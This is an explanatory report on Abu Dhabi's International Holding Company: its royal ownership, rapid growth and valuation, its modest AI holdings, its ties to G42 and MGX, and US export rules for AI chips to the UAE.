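# International Holding Company and Abu Dhabi's investment in artificial intelligence

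## What is International Holding Company and who controls it?

International Holding Company (IHC) is a conglomerate based in Abu Dhabi, the capital and richest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It is the largest company on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange. Its chief executive put the number of its subsidiaries at roughly 1,500 in the Financial Times' *How Abu Dhabi's economy came to be dominated by IHC* (2025). Their businesses range from property development and dredging to chicken farming and driving lessons. Royal Group, the private holding company of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, owns about 61% of IHC's shares. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both companies. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a younger brother of the country's president.

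Tahnoon chairs two other organisations that people often confuse with IHC. G42, founded in 2018, is an Abu Dhabi company that works on artificial intelligence (AI) and sells cloud computing. In 2024, G42 set up MGX, an AI investment fund, with Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

### Tahnoon's offices

Tahnoon became national security adviser in 2016 and chairman of IHC in April 2020, according to IHC's *Our Leadership*. He also chairs First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest lender, and since December 2020 he has sat on the council that oversees the emirate's finances and oil. In March 2023 he became chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a major sovereign wealth fund. The academic Christopher Davidson (2026) estimates in *Abu Dhabi's $275 billion secret* that Tahnoon controls more than $1.5 trillion in state capital. That total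 includes ADQ, a smaller state fund that no longer exists separately.

At least three of the four other directors IHC lists have ties to the company, Royal Group or the government. One is IHC's chief executive, another spent 16 years at Royal Group, and a third manages foreign relationships for the Ministry of Presidential Affairs and used to work at the Supreme Council for National Security.

Royal Group owns 61% of IHC's shares, so it can win an ordinary shareholder vote without anyone else's support. Its stake also limits IHC's free float, the share of its stock that outside investors can trade, to at most 39%. The free float is smaller if friendly investors hold some of the remaining shares and never sell.

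### From fish farm to conglomerate

In 1998 the UAE agreed to buy Mirage fighter jets from France. The deal obliged French defence contractors to invest in Abu Dhabi's civilian economy, an arrangement known as an offset. According to Davidson, one result was Asmak, a fish-farming venture meant to make the country's food supply more secure. Asmak stayed mostly in seafood for about twenty years.

IHC changed direction in 2019, when Syed Basar Shueb, an engineer, became chief executive. Davidson dates the start of the consolidation to some time after 2014, but by his figures nearly all the growth came after 2019. IHC's assets rose from $200 million that year to $72 billion in 2023.

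Royal Group moved companies it already owned into IHC, often for one dirham each according to Davidson, and for free according to the Financial Times. The newspaper had earlier counted about 40 of them, worth $4.7 billion.

An owner's reasons for giving companies away are not obvious. Davidson's explanation is that sellers valued access to IHC's network more than cash, while IHC kept its money for other purchases. That would make sense between unrelated parties, but Royal Group was on both sides of these deals. A simpler explanation is that it may have gained because the stock market valued the businesses more highly inside IHC than a private buyer would have. Suppose Royal Group gives IHC a business worth AED 100 million. At its current 61% stake, it keeps AED 61 million of that value through its IHC shares and gives the other shareholders AED 39 million. But if the transfer adds more than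 about AED 164 million to IHC's market value, Royal Group's stake gains more than the business was worth, at least on paper.

IHC then listed its own subsidiaries. Palms Sports, the food company Ghitha and the vehicle-leasing firm EasyLease joined the Abu Dhabi exchange in 2020. Alpha Dhabi, a construction and industrial group, followed in 2021, as did Multiply Group, the eighth IHC subsidiary on the main market. A listing gives a subsidiary's shares a public price, which makes them easier to sell, borrow against or swap for other companies. It also means that the same assets count twice in the exchange's total value, once in the subsidiary and once in IHC.

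IHC also bought from outsiders. It put $2 billion into India's Adani Group in 2022 and bought a majority of a Zambian copper mine in 2023 for about $1 billion. In 2025 it agreed to invest $1 billion in the Indian mortgage lender Sammaan Capital and to buy a state-owned bank in Pakistan. In April 2026 it took a majority stake in Richard Caring's London restaurants and clubs, including The Ivy and Annabel's, in a deal that valued them at about £1.4 billion. In *How IHC’s CEO plans to double the UAE’s $125B investment powerhouse* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Shueb said IHC would spend roughly $2 billion a month over the next four years and double in size by 2030. It plans to raise part of the money by selling $20 billion to $25 billion of minority holdings. IHC's total assets had reached AED 485.9 billion, or about $132 billion, by the end of September 2026, according to Al Bayan's *32.5 مليار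 درهم صافي أرباح «العالمية القابضة» بنمو 87 %* (2026).

### Why market value outran the share price

Two figures given for IHC's growth look contradictory. Its share price rose by 42,000% between 2019 and 2023, while its market value rose by over 125,000%, from about AED 700 million in 2019 to more than AED 880 billion in 2022.

The gap comes from new shares, because market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. A company with 100 shares at AED 10 each is worth AED 1,000. If it issues 200 new shares to buy another business and the price stays at AED 10, its market value rises to AED 3,000, but the original shareholders are no richer.

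IHC's market value rose about 1,250-fold and its share price about 420-fold, so the number of shares must have roughly tripled, though this is an estimate because the two periods don't match exactly. The rise in market value therefore overstates an early shareholder's gain by a factor of about three, but a 420-fold rise in the share price in four years still needs explaining.

### Regrouping, 2024 to 2026

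IHC has recently been reorganizing the businesses it acquired. In January 2024 it put more than $27 billion of assets into a new holding company, 2PointZero. In late 2025 it merged 2PointZero with Multiply Group and Ghitha into one listed company, which IHC valued at about AED 120 billion. IHC also announced Judan Financial Holding, which the news site Mubasher describes as dedicated to the group's financial businesses. By the autumn of 2026 Judan had bought 50.1% of Alpha Wave Global, an investment firm that manages more than $35 billion.

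L'imad Holding Company, which the Abu Dhabi government wholly owns, acquired 84.75% of the property developer Modon in 2025, according to Aletihad's *Modon Holding reports Dh13.8 billion revenue and Dh3.9 billion net profit* (2026). IHC was one of the sellers. In January 2026, L'imad absorbed ADQ, the state fund that Tahnoon had chaired.

IHC sold its 42.59% stake in Modon for AED 26.8 billion, according to Quartr's *International Holding Company (IHC) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Its subsidiary Alpha Dhabi sold an 8.5% stake for AED 5.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Alpha Dhabi posts record 2025 results as revenue soars to Dh78.8 billion*. Both prices value Modon at between AED 62 billion and AED 63 billion, which shows that the two sellers got the same terms but is weak evidence of what an unconnected buyer would have paid. The Financial Times reported that bankers call such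 deals "left pocket-right pocket" transactions because they pass assets between state funds and companies under royal control.

### Where the profit comes from

IHC (2026) reported revenue of AED 111.4 billion for 2025, up 29.1%, and profit after tax of AED 34.7 billion, up 35.1%. Total assets were AED 428.6 billion at the end of the year. Property and construction generated AED 44.2 billion of the revenue, and marine works and dredging generated AED 30.2 billion. The technology segment generated AED 4.2 billion, less than 4% of the total.

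IHC (2025) had reported a profit of AED 19.5 billion for the first nine months, which leaves AED 15.2 billion, or 44% of the year's profit, for the last three. The Modon sale closed in that quarter's accounts but accounts for only a small part of that profit. A seller books as profit only the difference between the sale price and the value at which it already carried the asset, and on Modon that difference was AED 2.8 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *IHC compounds gains as capital recycling accelerates*, which draws on IHC's management report. The sale of PAL Cooling, a district-cooling business, added AED 2.7 billion. Even if both gains fell in the fourth quarter, they cover only AED 5.5 billion of the AED 15.2 billion. The remaining AED 9.7 billion is not far above the AED 8.7 billion that IHC earned in the third quarter. IHC credited the year's growth to "margin expansion and investment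 income" and did not say how much came from each.

IHC's dependence on investment gains is much clearer in 2026. Its *Review report and interim financial information 30 June 2026* (2026) lists AED 20.2 billion of "investment and other income" for the first half of the year, against AED 3.6 billion a year before. That was equal to 72% of profit before tax for the same six months, which Aletihad's *IHC reports strong H1 2026, with revenue rising 34.5% to Dh64.9 billion* (2026) reports as AED 28.0 billion. Some of this income came from revaluation. TradeArabia's *IHC's Q1 profit soars 98.5% to $2.23 billion* attributes the first quarter's jump to investment income and "fair value gains", which are rises in the market value of IHC's assets and count as profit whether or not it sells them. Such profits vary from quarter to quarter, and IHC earned AED 8.2 billion after tax in the first quarter,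 about AED 18 billion in the second and about AED 6.3 billion in the third.

IHC's nine-month results, published in November 2026, show revenue of AED 100.5 billion and profit of AED 32.5 billion. Financial services earned about AED 19.9 billion of that profit on revenue of only AED 4.4 billion, and the other seven segments together earned AED 12.6 billion. A segment's profit can exceed its revenue because investment gains count towards profit but not revenue. IHC raised some of its cash by selling part of an early stake in the rocket company SpaceX after SpaceX listed its shares, though Al Bayan does not give the amount.

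IHC says the nine-month profit rose 87% from a year earlier. That implies a year-earlier profit of about AED 17.4 billion, but IHC originally reported AED 19.5 billion for that period, which would make the rise 67%. The year-earlier figure is probably lower now because it excludes Modon, which has since been sold.

### What the share price implies

IHC's shares stood at AED 399.50 in January 2026, according to a stored copy of Mubasher's *IHC generates 32% higher revenue in 9M-25*. The company earned AED 9.93 a share in 2025, so a buyer paid about AED 40 for each dirham of annual profit, a price-earnings ratio of about 40.

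The calculation has to use earnings per share rather than the headline profit of AED 34.7 billion, because part of that profit belongs to minority shareholders in many of IHC's subsidiaries. The Financial Times put IHC's market value at $240 billion, or about AED 880 billion, in December 2025. At AED 399.50 a share, that implies about 2.2 billion shares. With earnings of AED 9.93 per share, IHC's own shareholders earned about AED 22 billion. The rest, more than a third of the profit, went to the minority shareholders.

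The ratio is also sensitive to those investment gains. Earnings for the first nine months of 2025 were only AED 4.63 a share, and stretching them over a full year gives a ratio of about 65. Earnings for the twelve months to September 2026 come to about AED 15 a share, which at the January price would bring it down to 27. (The price may have moved: in April 2026 Davidson put the company's value at close to a trillion dirhams.)

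Another measure is book value, meaning assets minus debts. The part belonging to IHC's own shareholders was about AED 153 billion at the end of 2025, and the company's market value was nearly six times that. The shares may be expensive, or the books may understate the assets. Accounting rules allow a company to record transfers from its parent at the parent's old cost, and a business acquired cheaply years ago may be worth far more now. Deciding between the two explanations would take independent valuations of the subsidiaries, but at the end of 2025 no bank published research on IHC and no agency rated its credit.

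### The critics and Davidson's defence

Journalists have puzzled over the stock for years. Bloomberg called a 2,819% rise within twelve months "mysterious", and the Wall Street Journal headlined an article "A $236 Billion Stock-Market Enigma". Their underlying complaint is that few shares change hands. When trading is thin, a handful of deals sets the price for all 2.2 billion shares, and nobody could get the resulting market value by selling them. The price also hardly moves. Mubasher quoted AED 399.60 in November 2025, AED 0.10 away from the January figure, though two prices cannot show what happened in between.

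In January 2024, when IHC created 2PointZero, Reuters Breakingviews objected that the company had not published what it paid Royal Group for the transferred assets. This seems the most serious of the financial criticisms, because an outside shareholder who doesn't know the price of a deal between the company and its controlling owner can't tell who gained from it. Bankers who spoke privately to the Financial Times also doubted the valuations.

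Other critics worry more about Abu Dhabi's economy than about IHC's shareholders. IHC made up 41.5% of the exchange's main index in December 2025. Karen Young of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think-tank, warned of "crowding out" of private business, and some private executives said competition was rigged. The regulators, the state funds and the largest competitor all answer to the same family.

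Shueb has replied to some of this. He told the newspaper that 54% of IHC's revenue comes from outside the UAE and that recent purchases would take the share towards 65%. This shows that IHC is growing faster abroad, but it doesn't help a hotel owner in Abu Dhabi who has to compete with it. Shueb also weakened the point somewhat by adding, "Locally, whatever we can capture, we have captured those things." He said that IHC gets "zero preference" in public tenders but gave no figures to support this, and neither reply addresses the transfer prices.

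Davidson, whose book *Abu Dhabi's IHC* was due out in June 2026, makes a bolder defence. He calls the model "sovereign capitalism": one person holds control, plans for the long term and can move money faster than a Western board or a democratic government could. He counts the one-dirham transfers among its achievements. He also argues that IHC enjoys an "intelligence premium", since diplomatic intelligence, assessments of political risk and market information all reach the same man. (His article lists G42's turn from Chinese to American partners as another success and calls G42 an IHC subsidiary. The Financial Times describes it as another group that Tahnoon controls, and its record should not count for or against IHC.)

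This defence concedes much to the critics, because the intelligence premium comes from the conflict of interest they object to. If IHC invests better because its chairman reads security briefings, anyone who sells to IHC or bids against it is at a disadvantage that no disclosure rule will fix. Davidson grants that critics and admirers "both have a point", and he had told the Financial Times that IHC's dominance of the market was "off-putting to many outside investors".

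His evidence for the model's success is mostly growth in assets and in the share price. But the family already owned some of those assets before they moved into IHC, and the share price is itself in dispute. The November 2026 results offer better evidence for his view, since combined profit in the seven segments outside financial services rose by 37.5%. That increase does not depend on IHC's share price, although some of it came from newly bought companies.

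## What AI does IHC own, and how is it tied to G42 and MGX?

IHC's disclosed AI holdings make up less than 2% of its assets. They include a minority stake in one of G42's subsidiaries and half of an investment firm whose funds own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers. IHC does not control G42, and there is no sign that it owns any of MGX, although Tahnoon chairs all three.

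### How much of the business is AI?

IHC's technology segment brought in only 3.8% of its revenue in 2025. This share partly overstates IHC's AI business, because the group's technology businesses include ordinary IT suppliers. IHC (2023) listed the communications firm Emircom, the cybersecurity provider CyberGate and the systems integrator Royal Technology Solutions among them. The share also misses some AI business because it leaves out companies in which IHC has only a minority stake.

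The AI subsidiaries that IHC added in the first half of 2026 are tiny. International Holding Company's *Review report and interim financial information* (2026) lists ZySec AI, a research and consulting company in which IHC bought an 80% stake for AED 1.8 million, and Qyrium, a new American company meant to connect AI suppliers with customers in the region. Both belong to IHC's subsidiary Infinia Technologies. IHC sold 6% of Infinia for about AED 16 million in the same period, which values Infinia at roughly AED 266 million, or less than 0.1% of IHC's assets.

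These figures seem inconsistent with what Shueb told Edgecliffe-Johnson in January 2026, "If there's no AI, there's no investment. Forget it." He meant that before IHC enters a new business, it has to see a way for AI to help that business grow faster or reach new markets, not that the business has to be an AI company.

It is hard to think of a business that would fail that test. A packaging company could pass it, and IHC bought one the following month. IHC paid AED 1.85 billion for the businesses it acquired in the first half of 2026. Baobab, which makes small loans in Africa, cost AED 866 million and the Italian packaging group cost AED 704 million, while ZySec accounted for 0.1% of the total. IHC had agreed some of these deals before Shueb spoke, so they are imperfect evidence of how it applies his rule.

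### Presight and Space42

Presight, a G42 subsidiary, sells data-analysis and AI systems. IHC bought 15% of it when Presight listed on the Abu Dhabi exchange in March 2023, and holds the shares through a subsidiary called International Tech Group. *G42 sells 2% stake in Presight to institutional investors to boost liquidity* (Reddy, 2025) put Presight's market value at AED 19.73 billion, which made IHC's stake worth about AED 3 billion, or 0.7% of IHC's assets at the end of 2025. Presight AI's *Reports and consolidated financial statements* show a 2025 profit of AED 583 million for Presight's shareholders. IHC's 15% share of that is AED 87 million, about 0.25% of IHC's own AED 34.7 billion profit that year.

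G42 controls Presight, having kept about 68.5% of the shares after its September sale (G42, 2025). Shareholders other than G42 and IHC hold 16.5%. Sultan Al Jaber, who also runs the state oil company ADNOC, chairs Presight's board, and neither Tahnoon nor Shueb sits on it.

IHC also bought 15% of Bayanat, a G42 company that analyses maps and satellite data. In October 2024 Bayanat merged with the satellite operator Yahsat to form Space42. Bayanat's shareholders received 54% of the merged company, so IHC's stake would have shrunk to about 8% if it kept all its shares. It is unclear whether IHC kept them. It held about AED 11.9 billion of listed shares as financial investments in June 2026, but its accounts do not name the companies.

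### Alpha Wave

In March 2026, Judan, IHC's new financial group, agreed to buy 50.1% of Alpha Wave Global. The National's *IHC's Judan buys stake in OpenAI investor Alpha Wave* (2026) names the rocket company SpaceX as Alpha Wave's biggest investment and also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI chipmaker Cerebras. SpaceX also develops AI, having taken over Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. The companies did not announce a price, but IHC's half-year accounts record the 50.1% stakes in three Alpha Wave entities at AED 1.84 billion, or about $500 million.

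That money bought part of a fund manager, not shares in OpenAI. The shares belong to the funds' investors, and the manager earns fees and a cut of the profits. If a fund's OpenAI shares gain $1 billion and the manager takes 20%, a common rate, the manager gets $200 million, of which Judan's half is about $100 million. The investors get the other $800 million. Judan also can't run the firm alone, because IHC classes Alpha Wave as a joint venture, so the owners must agree on the main decisions. The companies said the deal was meant to speed up the launch of a life insurance business built around AI.

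IHC gains more exposure when its own companies invest in the funds. In October 2026 its subsidiary Alpha Dhabi committed $1 billion to Alpha Wave III, a fund that will target fast-growing AI companies, according to Khan (2026), in *Alpha Dhabi commits $1bn for global AI investments*. Alpha Wave Global manages the fund, according to TradeArabia's *Alpha Dhabi plans $1bn investment in 'Alpha Wave III'* (2026), so one IHC company will be a client of a manager that another half-owns. Alpha Dhabi may not have paid the full amount yet, because investors pay their commitments when the manager asks for the money. Part of any gain will belong to Alpha Dhabi's outside shareholders. Chimera, another IHC company, launched a technology fund with Alpha Wave about four years before the Judan deal. That fund started with $2 billion of commitments, but The National does not report how much came from Chimera.

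Presight, the Alpha Wave stake and the full Alpha Wave III commitment come to about AED 8.5 billion, or 1.8% of IHC's assets in June 2026. The true figure could be much higher, because IHC held AED 90.3 billion of unlisted shares that month, up from AED 60.3 billion six months earlier, and does not name the companies in its accounts. Gains in the value of its investments made up AED 17.6 billion, or most, of its profit before tax for the half-year. Some of those gains may have come from AI companies, but outsiders can't check.

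### Who owns G42 and MGX?

Davidson's description of G42 as an IHC subsidiary does not fit the companies' filings. If IHC controlled G42, it would also control Presight through G42's 68.5% stake. But IHC called Presight "a G42 Group subsidiary" when it bought its 15% stake, and Presight names G42's holding company as its parent and controlling party.

A small IHC stake in G42 is harder to rule out, because G42 is private and discloses little about its shareholders. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* traces G42's main investors and does not include IHC among them. G42 started under Royal Group in 2018. Mubadala gained a stake in 2020 by merging two of its technology companies, Injazat and Khazna, into G42. The American investment firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024.

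IHC's accounts also set a rough ceiling. In June 2026 it held about AED 12.9 billion of investments inside the UAE at fair value, and that total probably includes its Presight shares. Any passive stake in G42 would have to fit within it. (A stake big enough to give IHC significant influence would appear elsewhere in the accounts, under associates.)

MGX's founders, G42 and Mubadala, have not disclosed how they divide its ownership, and no available filing shows an IHC stake. MGX also invests far more in AI than IHC does. It has raised $49 billion through an AI fund and wants more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. By comparison, IHC's AED 8.5 billion is about $2.3 billion.

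| Organisation | Known owners or founders | IHC's stake | Other links to IHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Royal Group interests, Mubadala, Silver Lake, Microsoft | None documented | Same chairman; worked on IHC's board software; used an IHC broker |
| MGX | Founded by G42 and Mubadala | None documented | Same chairman |
| Presight | G42, about 68.5% | 15% | IHC broker helped to sell its shares |
| Space42 | G42 and Mubadala are the main owners | Had 15% of its predecessor Bayanat; current stake unclear | None documented |
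| Khazna | G42 (majority), MGX, Silver Lake | None documented | None documented |
| Alpha Wave Global | Judan and Alpha Wave's other owners | 50.1%, through Judan | Manages money for Alpha Dhabi |

International Securities, the broker in the table, is an IHC subsidiary that helped sell G42's shares in Presight to investors in 2025. First Abu Dhabi Bank, which Tahnoon chairs, also worked on the sale.

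G42 and MGX have closer ties to each other than either has to IHC. MEED reported that MGX owns part of Khazna, which is now G42's data-centre company. G42 and MGX also share directors. Silver Lake (2021) listed G42's board as Tahnoon; G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao; Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak; the head of Abu Dhabi's finance department; and Silver Lake's Egon Durban. Al Mubarak and Xiao later joined MGX's board. Of the five, only Tahnoon also sat on IHC's board.

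Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager, is tied to IHC. IHC's accounts list companies owned by Lunate Holding as subsidiaries, and IHC expects Judan to oversee Lunate Capital once regulators approve. Judan says it is responsible for more than $237 billion. That is about twice IHC's total assets at the end of 2025, about $117 billion, so much of it must be clients' money.

### G42's origins and companies

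Before G42, Xiao worked at the American software company MicroStrategy and then ran Pegasus, the data-analysis arm of the Emirati cybersecurity company DarkMatter. In January 2019 Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters reported that former American intelligence staff had hacked activists, journalists and foreign governments for the UAE in an operation called Project Raven. They reported that DarkMatter took over the project in 2016. DarkMatter denied any part in hacking. In 2021 three Americans who had done such work for an Emirati company agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges, which did not name Xiao or G42.

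G42 is linked to ToTok, a calling app that became popular in the UAE because the country blocked most rivals. In December 2019 the New York Times, citing unnamed American officials, reported that the UAE government used ToTok to track its users' conversations and movements. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The Associated Press then found from company records that G42 was the sole registered shareholder of the company behind it. The app's co-creator denied that it was a spying tool, and a security researcher who examined the code for the Times found no hidden back door. But an app can track users without a back door if they let it see their contacts and location. No court has tested the spying allegation.

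G42's early work included testing and vaccination programmes with Abu Dhabi's health department during the COVID-19 pandemic. Besides Presight and its stake in Space42, G42 now has Core42, which sells cloud computing; Inception, which builds AI models and products; and M42, a healthcare company it formed with Mubadala. Khazna had 40 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2020 and more than 300 by the end of 2023. In 2025, the telecoms company e& agreed to sell its 40% stake in Khazna for $2.2 billion, which valued Khazna at $5.5 billion.

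Abu Dhabi also builds its own AI models, but IHC does not own any of the main ones. Inception released Jais, an Arabic and English language model, in 2023 with the American chipmaker Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-backed research university. The Technology Innovation Institute, a separate government laboratory, develops the Falcon models. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By early 2026, the university had a large base model of its own. Anyone can download versions of all three families. They are useful for Arabic and for research, but none is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models currently available.

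### Aiden Insight and RIQ

In February 2024 IHC gave a non-voting observer seat on its board to software called Aiden Insight. Elbahrawy (2024) reported in *UAE’s biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft* that it would analyse business and market data, assess risks and monitor compliance. Shueb described it at the time as "powered by G42 in collaboration with Microsoft" in a statement carried by Trends MENA. A year later IHC (2025) said a company called aleria had developed it entirely in the UAE. That release does not mention G42 or Microsoft, or explain the change.

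By then, IHC said, the software combined financial data from every subsidiary in a single dashboard, answered spoken questions and produced reports. Shueb said that executives had "adopted and implemented" its recommendations, but he gave no example and no figure for money saved or earned. The release also includes a statement attributed to Aiden Insight that praises the software's work, which is not evidence. A dashboard could well help a board that oversees more than 1,000 companies, with or without AI. To show that the software affects decisions, IHC would have to publish some recommendations and what happened after the board followed or rejected them.

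RIQ, a more substantial business, is a reinsurer, meaning it insures insurance companies against large losses. IHC launched it in 2025 with the American asset manager BlackRock and Lunate, which is part of IHC's own group. RIQ has more than $1 billion in equity and aims to take on more than $10 billion of liabilities. Shueb told Edgecliffe-Johnson that RIQ had built AI into its data analysis and pricing "from day one".

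If RIQ's AI prices risk better than similar reinsurers do, its claims should be lower than theirs relative to premiums, over enough years to include some bad ones. RIQ is too young for that comparison. Its early sales will be weak evidence of how well its AI prices risk, because they depend partly on connected customers. IHC announced ten-year agreements under which RIQ will work with IHC, its parent, and ADNOC, the state oil company, together targeting more than $1 billion in premiums.

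## Why did the United States restrict AI chips to the UAE and then ease the rules?

The United States restricted AI chip exports to the UAE in 2023 because officials feared that China would get access to the chips there. Many of those fears were about G42. From 2025 the United States eased the rules in return for security promises and investment, and it later gave the UAE's military help against Iran as another reason. Critics suspect another motive, because Tahnoon and MGX did large deals with a cryptocurrency company linked to President Donald Trump's family.

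### How a chip licence works

An export licence is US government permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, and names the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips and regular reports on where they are. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan if they depend on American technology.

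Licences for the UAE have to address two risks. The first is that a buyer could ship the chips on to China. Inspectors can check for this by counting the chips in a data centre. The second is that a Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet and train AI models on them. Counting chips wouldn't detect this because no hardware moves, so the data centre's operator has to find out who its customers are and who owns those customers.

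### G42's ties to China

Huawei, a Chinese technology company on a US trade blacklist, supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. G42 also worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI on COVID-19 testing. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials feared G42 could pass advanced technology and genetic data to China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House of Representatives' China committee, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42.

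Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee later published a more specific allegation in their report *American National Security for Sale*. Citing an October 2025 Financial Times story, they wrote that American intelligence from the Biden years showed G42 had supplied technology that helped China improve its missiles. The intelligence itself is not public.

G42 responded by siding with the United States. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that it would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023) and that it was accountable for the safety of any data American partners shared with it. In February 2024 G42 said it had also sold its Chinese investments. *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, a Jerusalem Post summary of a Wall Street Journal story, describes a CIA operative who investigated G42's links with China and later helped Abu Dhabi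 meet Washington's security demands.

Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. G42 had agreed to cut ties with Huawei to make the deal possible, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025). G42 also agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The companies signed a security agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, that restricts how G42 can use and share Microsoft's technology. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would separate from China entirely.

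In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, the investment manager now tied to IHC, had taken over G42's China fund. The Senate Democrats treat the transfer as an attempt to hide G42's ties to Beijing. It did much less to cut those ties than a sale to an unconnected buyer would have, because the fund stayed within Tahnoon's network.

Huawei equipment was probably a greater security risk than the fund's shares in Chinese companies. The equipment, and the engineers who maintain it, might give Huawei access to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, while owning shares in a Chinese company doesn't give that company access. G42's promise to remove the equipment therefore matters more than its promise to divest. Outsiders have to rely on G42, Microsoft and the US government for evidence that G42 removed it.

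### From the 2023 rule to the 2025 agreement

The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to the UAE and other countries because it worried that China might obtain chips through intermediaries. The new rule used existing lists of countries, and the UAE was already on one for missile technology.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips without limits, countries such as China could buy none, and the UAE fell into the middle tier, with a cap on how many it could buy. The rule also covered renting chips. In it, BIS warned cloud companies that helping a customer from outside a short list of favoured countries to train an advanced model created "a substantial risk" of an illegal export,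 since the finished model is easy to copy abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. That removed the planned cap, but the UAE still needed licences under the 2023 requirement.

Abu Dhabi was lobbying hard by then. Tahnoon met Trump in Washington in March 2025, and the White House then announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The pledge is almost as large as the $1.5 trillion of state capital that Davidson estimates Tahnoon controls, so it is unlikely to be all new money. It would be much easier to keep if it counted investments the UAE already planned or money it moved between American assets. Tahnoon and G42 executives returned repeatedly that year to see Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

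In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States, to be built by G42 with American partners. At full size, the campus would use as much electricity as about 3.5 million homes. Under the preliminary terms, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies working in the UAE would get the rest. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to match its spending at home with investment in American AI data centres.

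The United States took months to grant the licences. Microsoft had already brought in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under Biden-era licences. In September 2025 it received permission to bring in the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, using Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips. Microsoft put its total UAE spending at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029, including its investment in G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 GB300 chips for G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. Microsoft's September licence covered fewer physical chips than G42's, because the 60,400 figure counts A100 equivalents and one GB300 does the work of several A100s.

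### How far has Stargate UAE got?

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt group of data centres that G42 is building for OpenAI. Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners. G42 planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

A GB300 draws about 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the processors and networking around it, so the 200-megawatt first phase could power about 100,000 of them, or perhaps 80,000 if the 200 megawatts also has to cover cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimates that this phase would hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. A GB300 does about two and a half times as much work as an H100, so this estimate also comes to roughly 100,000 GB300s. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build gigawatt Stargate data center in the UAE* (2025), citing Reuters, gives 100,000 chips for the whole gigawatt,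 but at 2 kilowatts each, a gigawatt could power about 500,000. The 35,000 chips in G42's licence would fill about a third of the first phase.

Epoch AI still listed no working capacity at the site on November 18, 2026. It expected the first 200 megawatts in December, but its newest satellite image was a year old. Its median estimate for the full gigawatt was January 2028.

The rest of the campus may be spread across several sites. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Four of them said the project would probably become a network of sites across the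 country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under "continuous review".

### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE to a more favourable group of countries (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Membership would normally have exempted the whole country from the chip licence requirement, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients it named. Some of these recipients can also use a wider exemption, Strategic Trade Authorization, for items such as military equipment and satellites.

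| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Wider exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud arm | Yes, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No |
| Other companies, including IHC and state-owned companies | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them to the list |

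The rule gives no reason why an investment fund such as MGX would need chips, but MGX owns part of Khazna, a data-centre company. Companies outside the list can ask to join it. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

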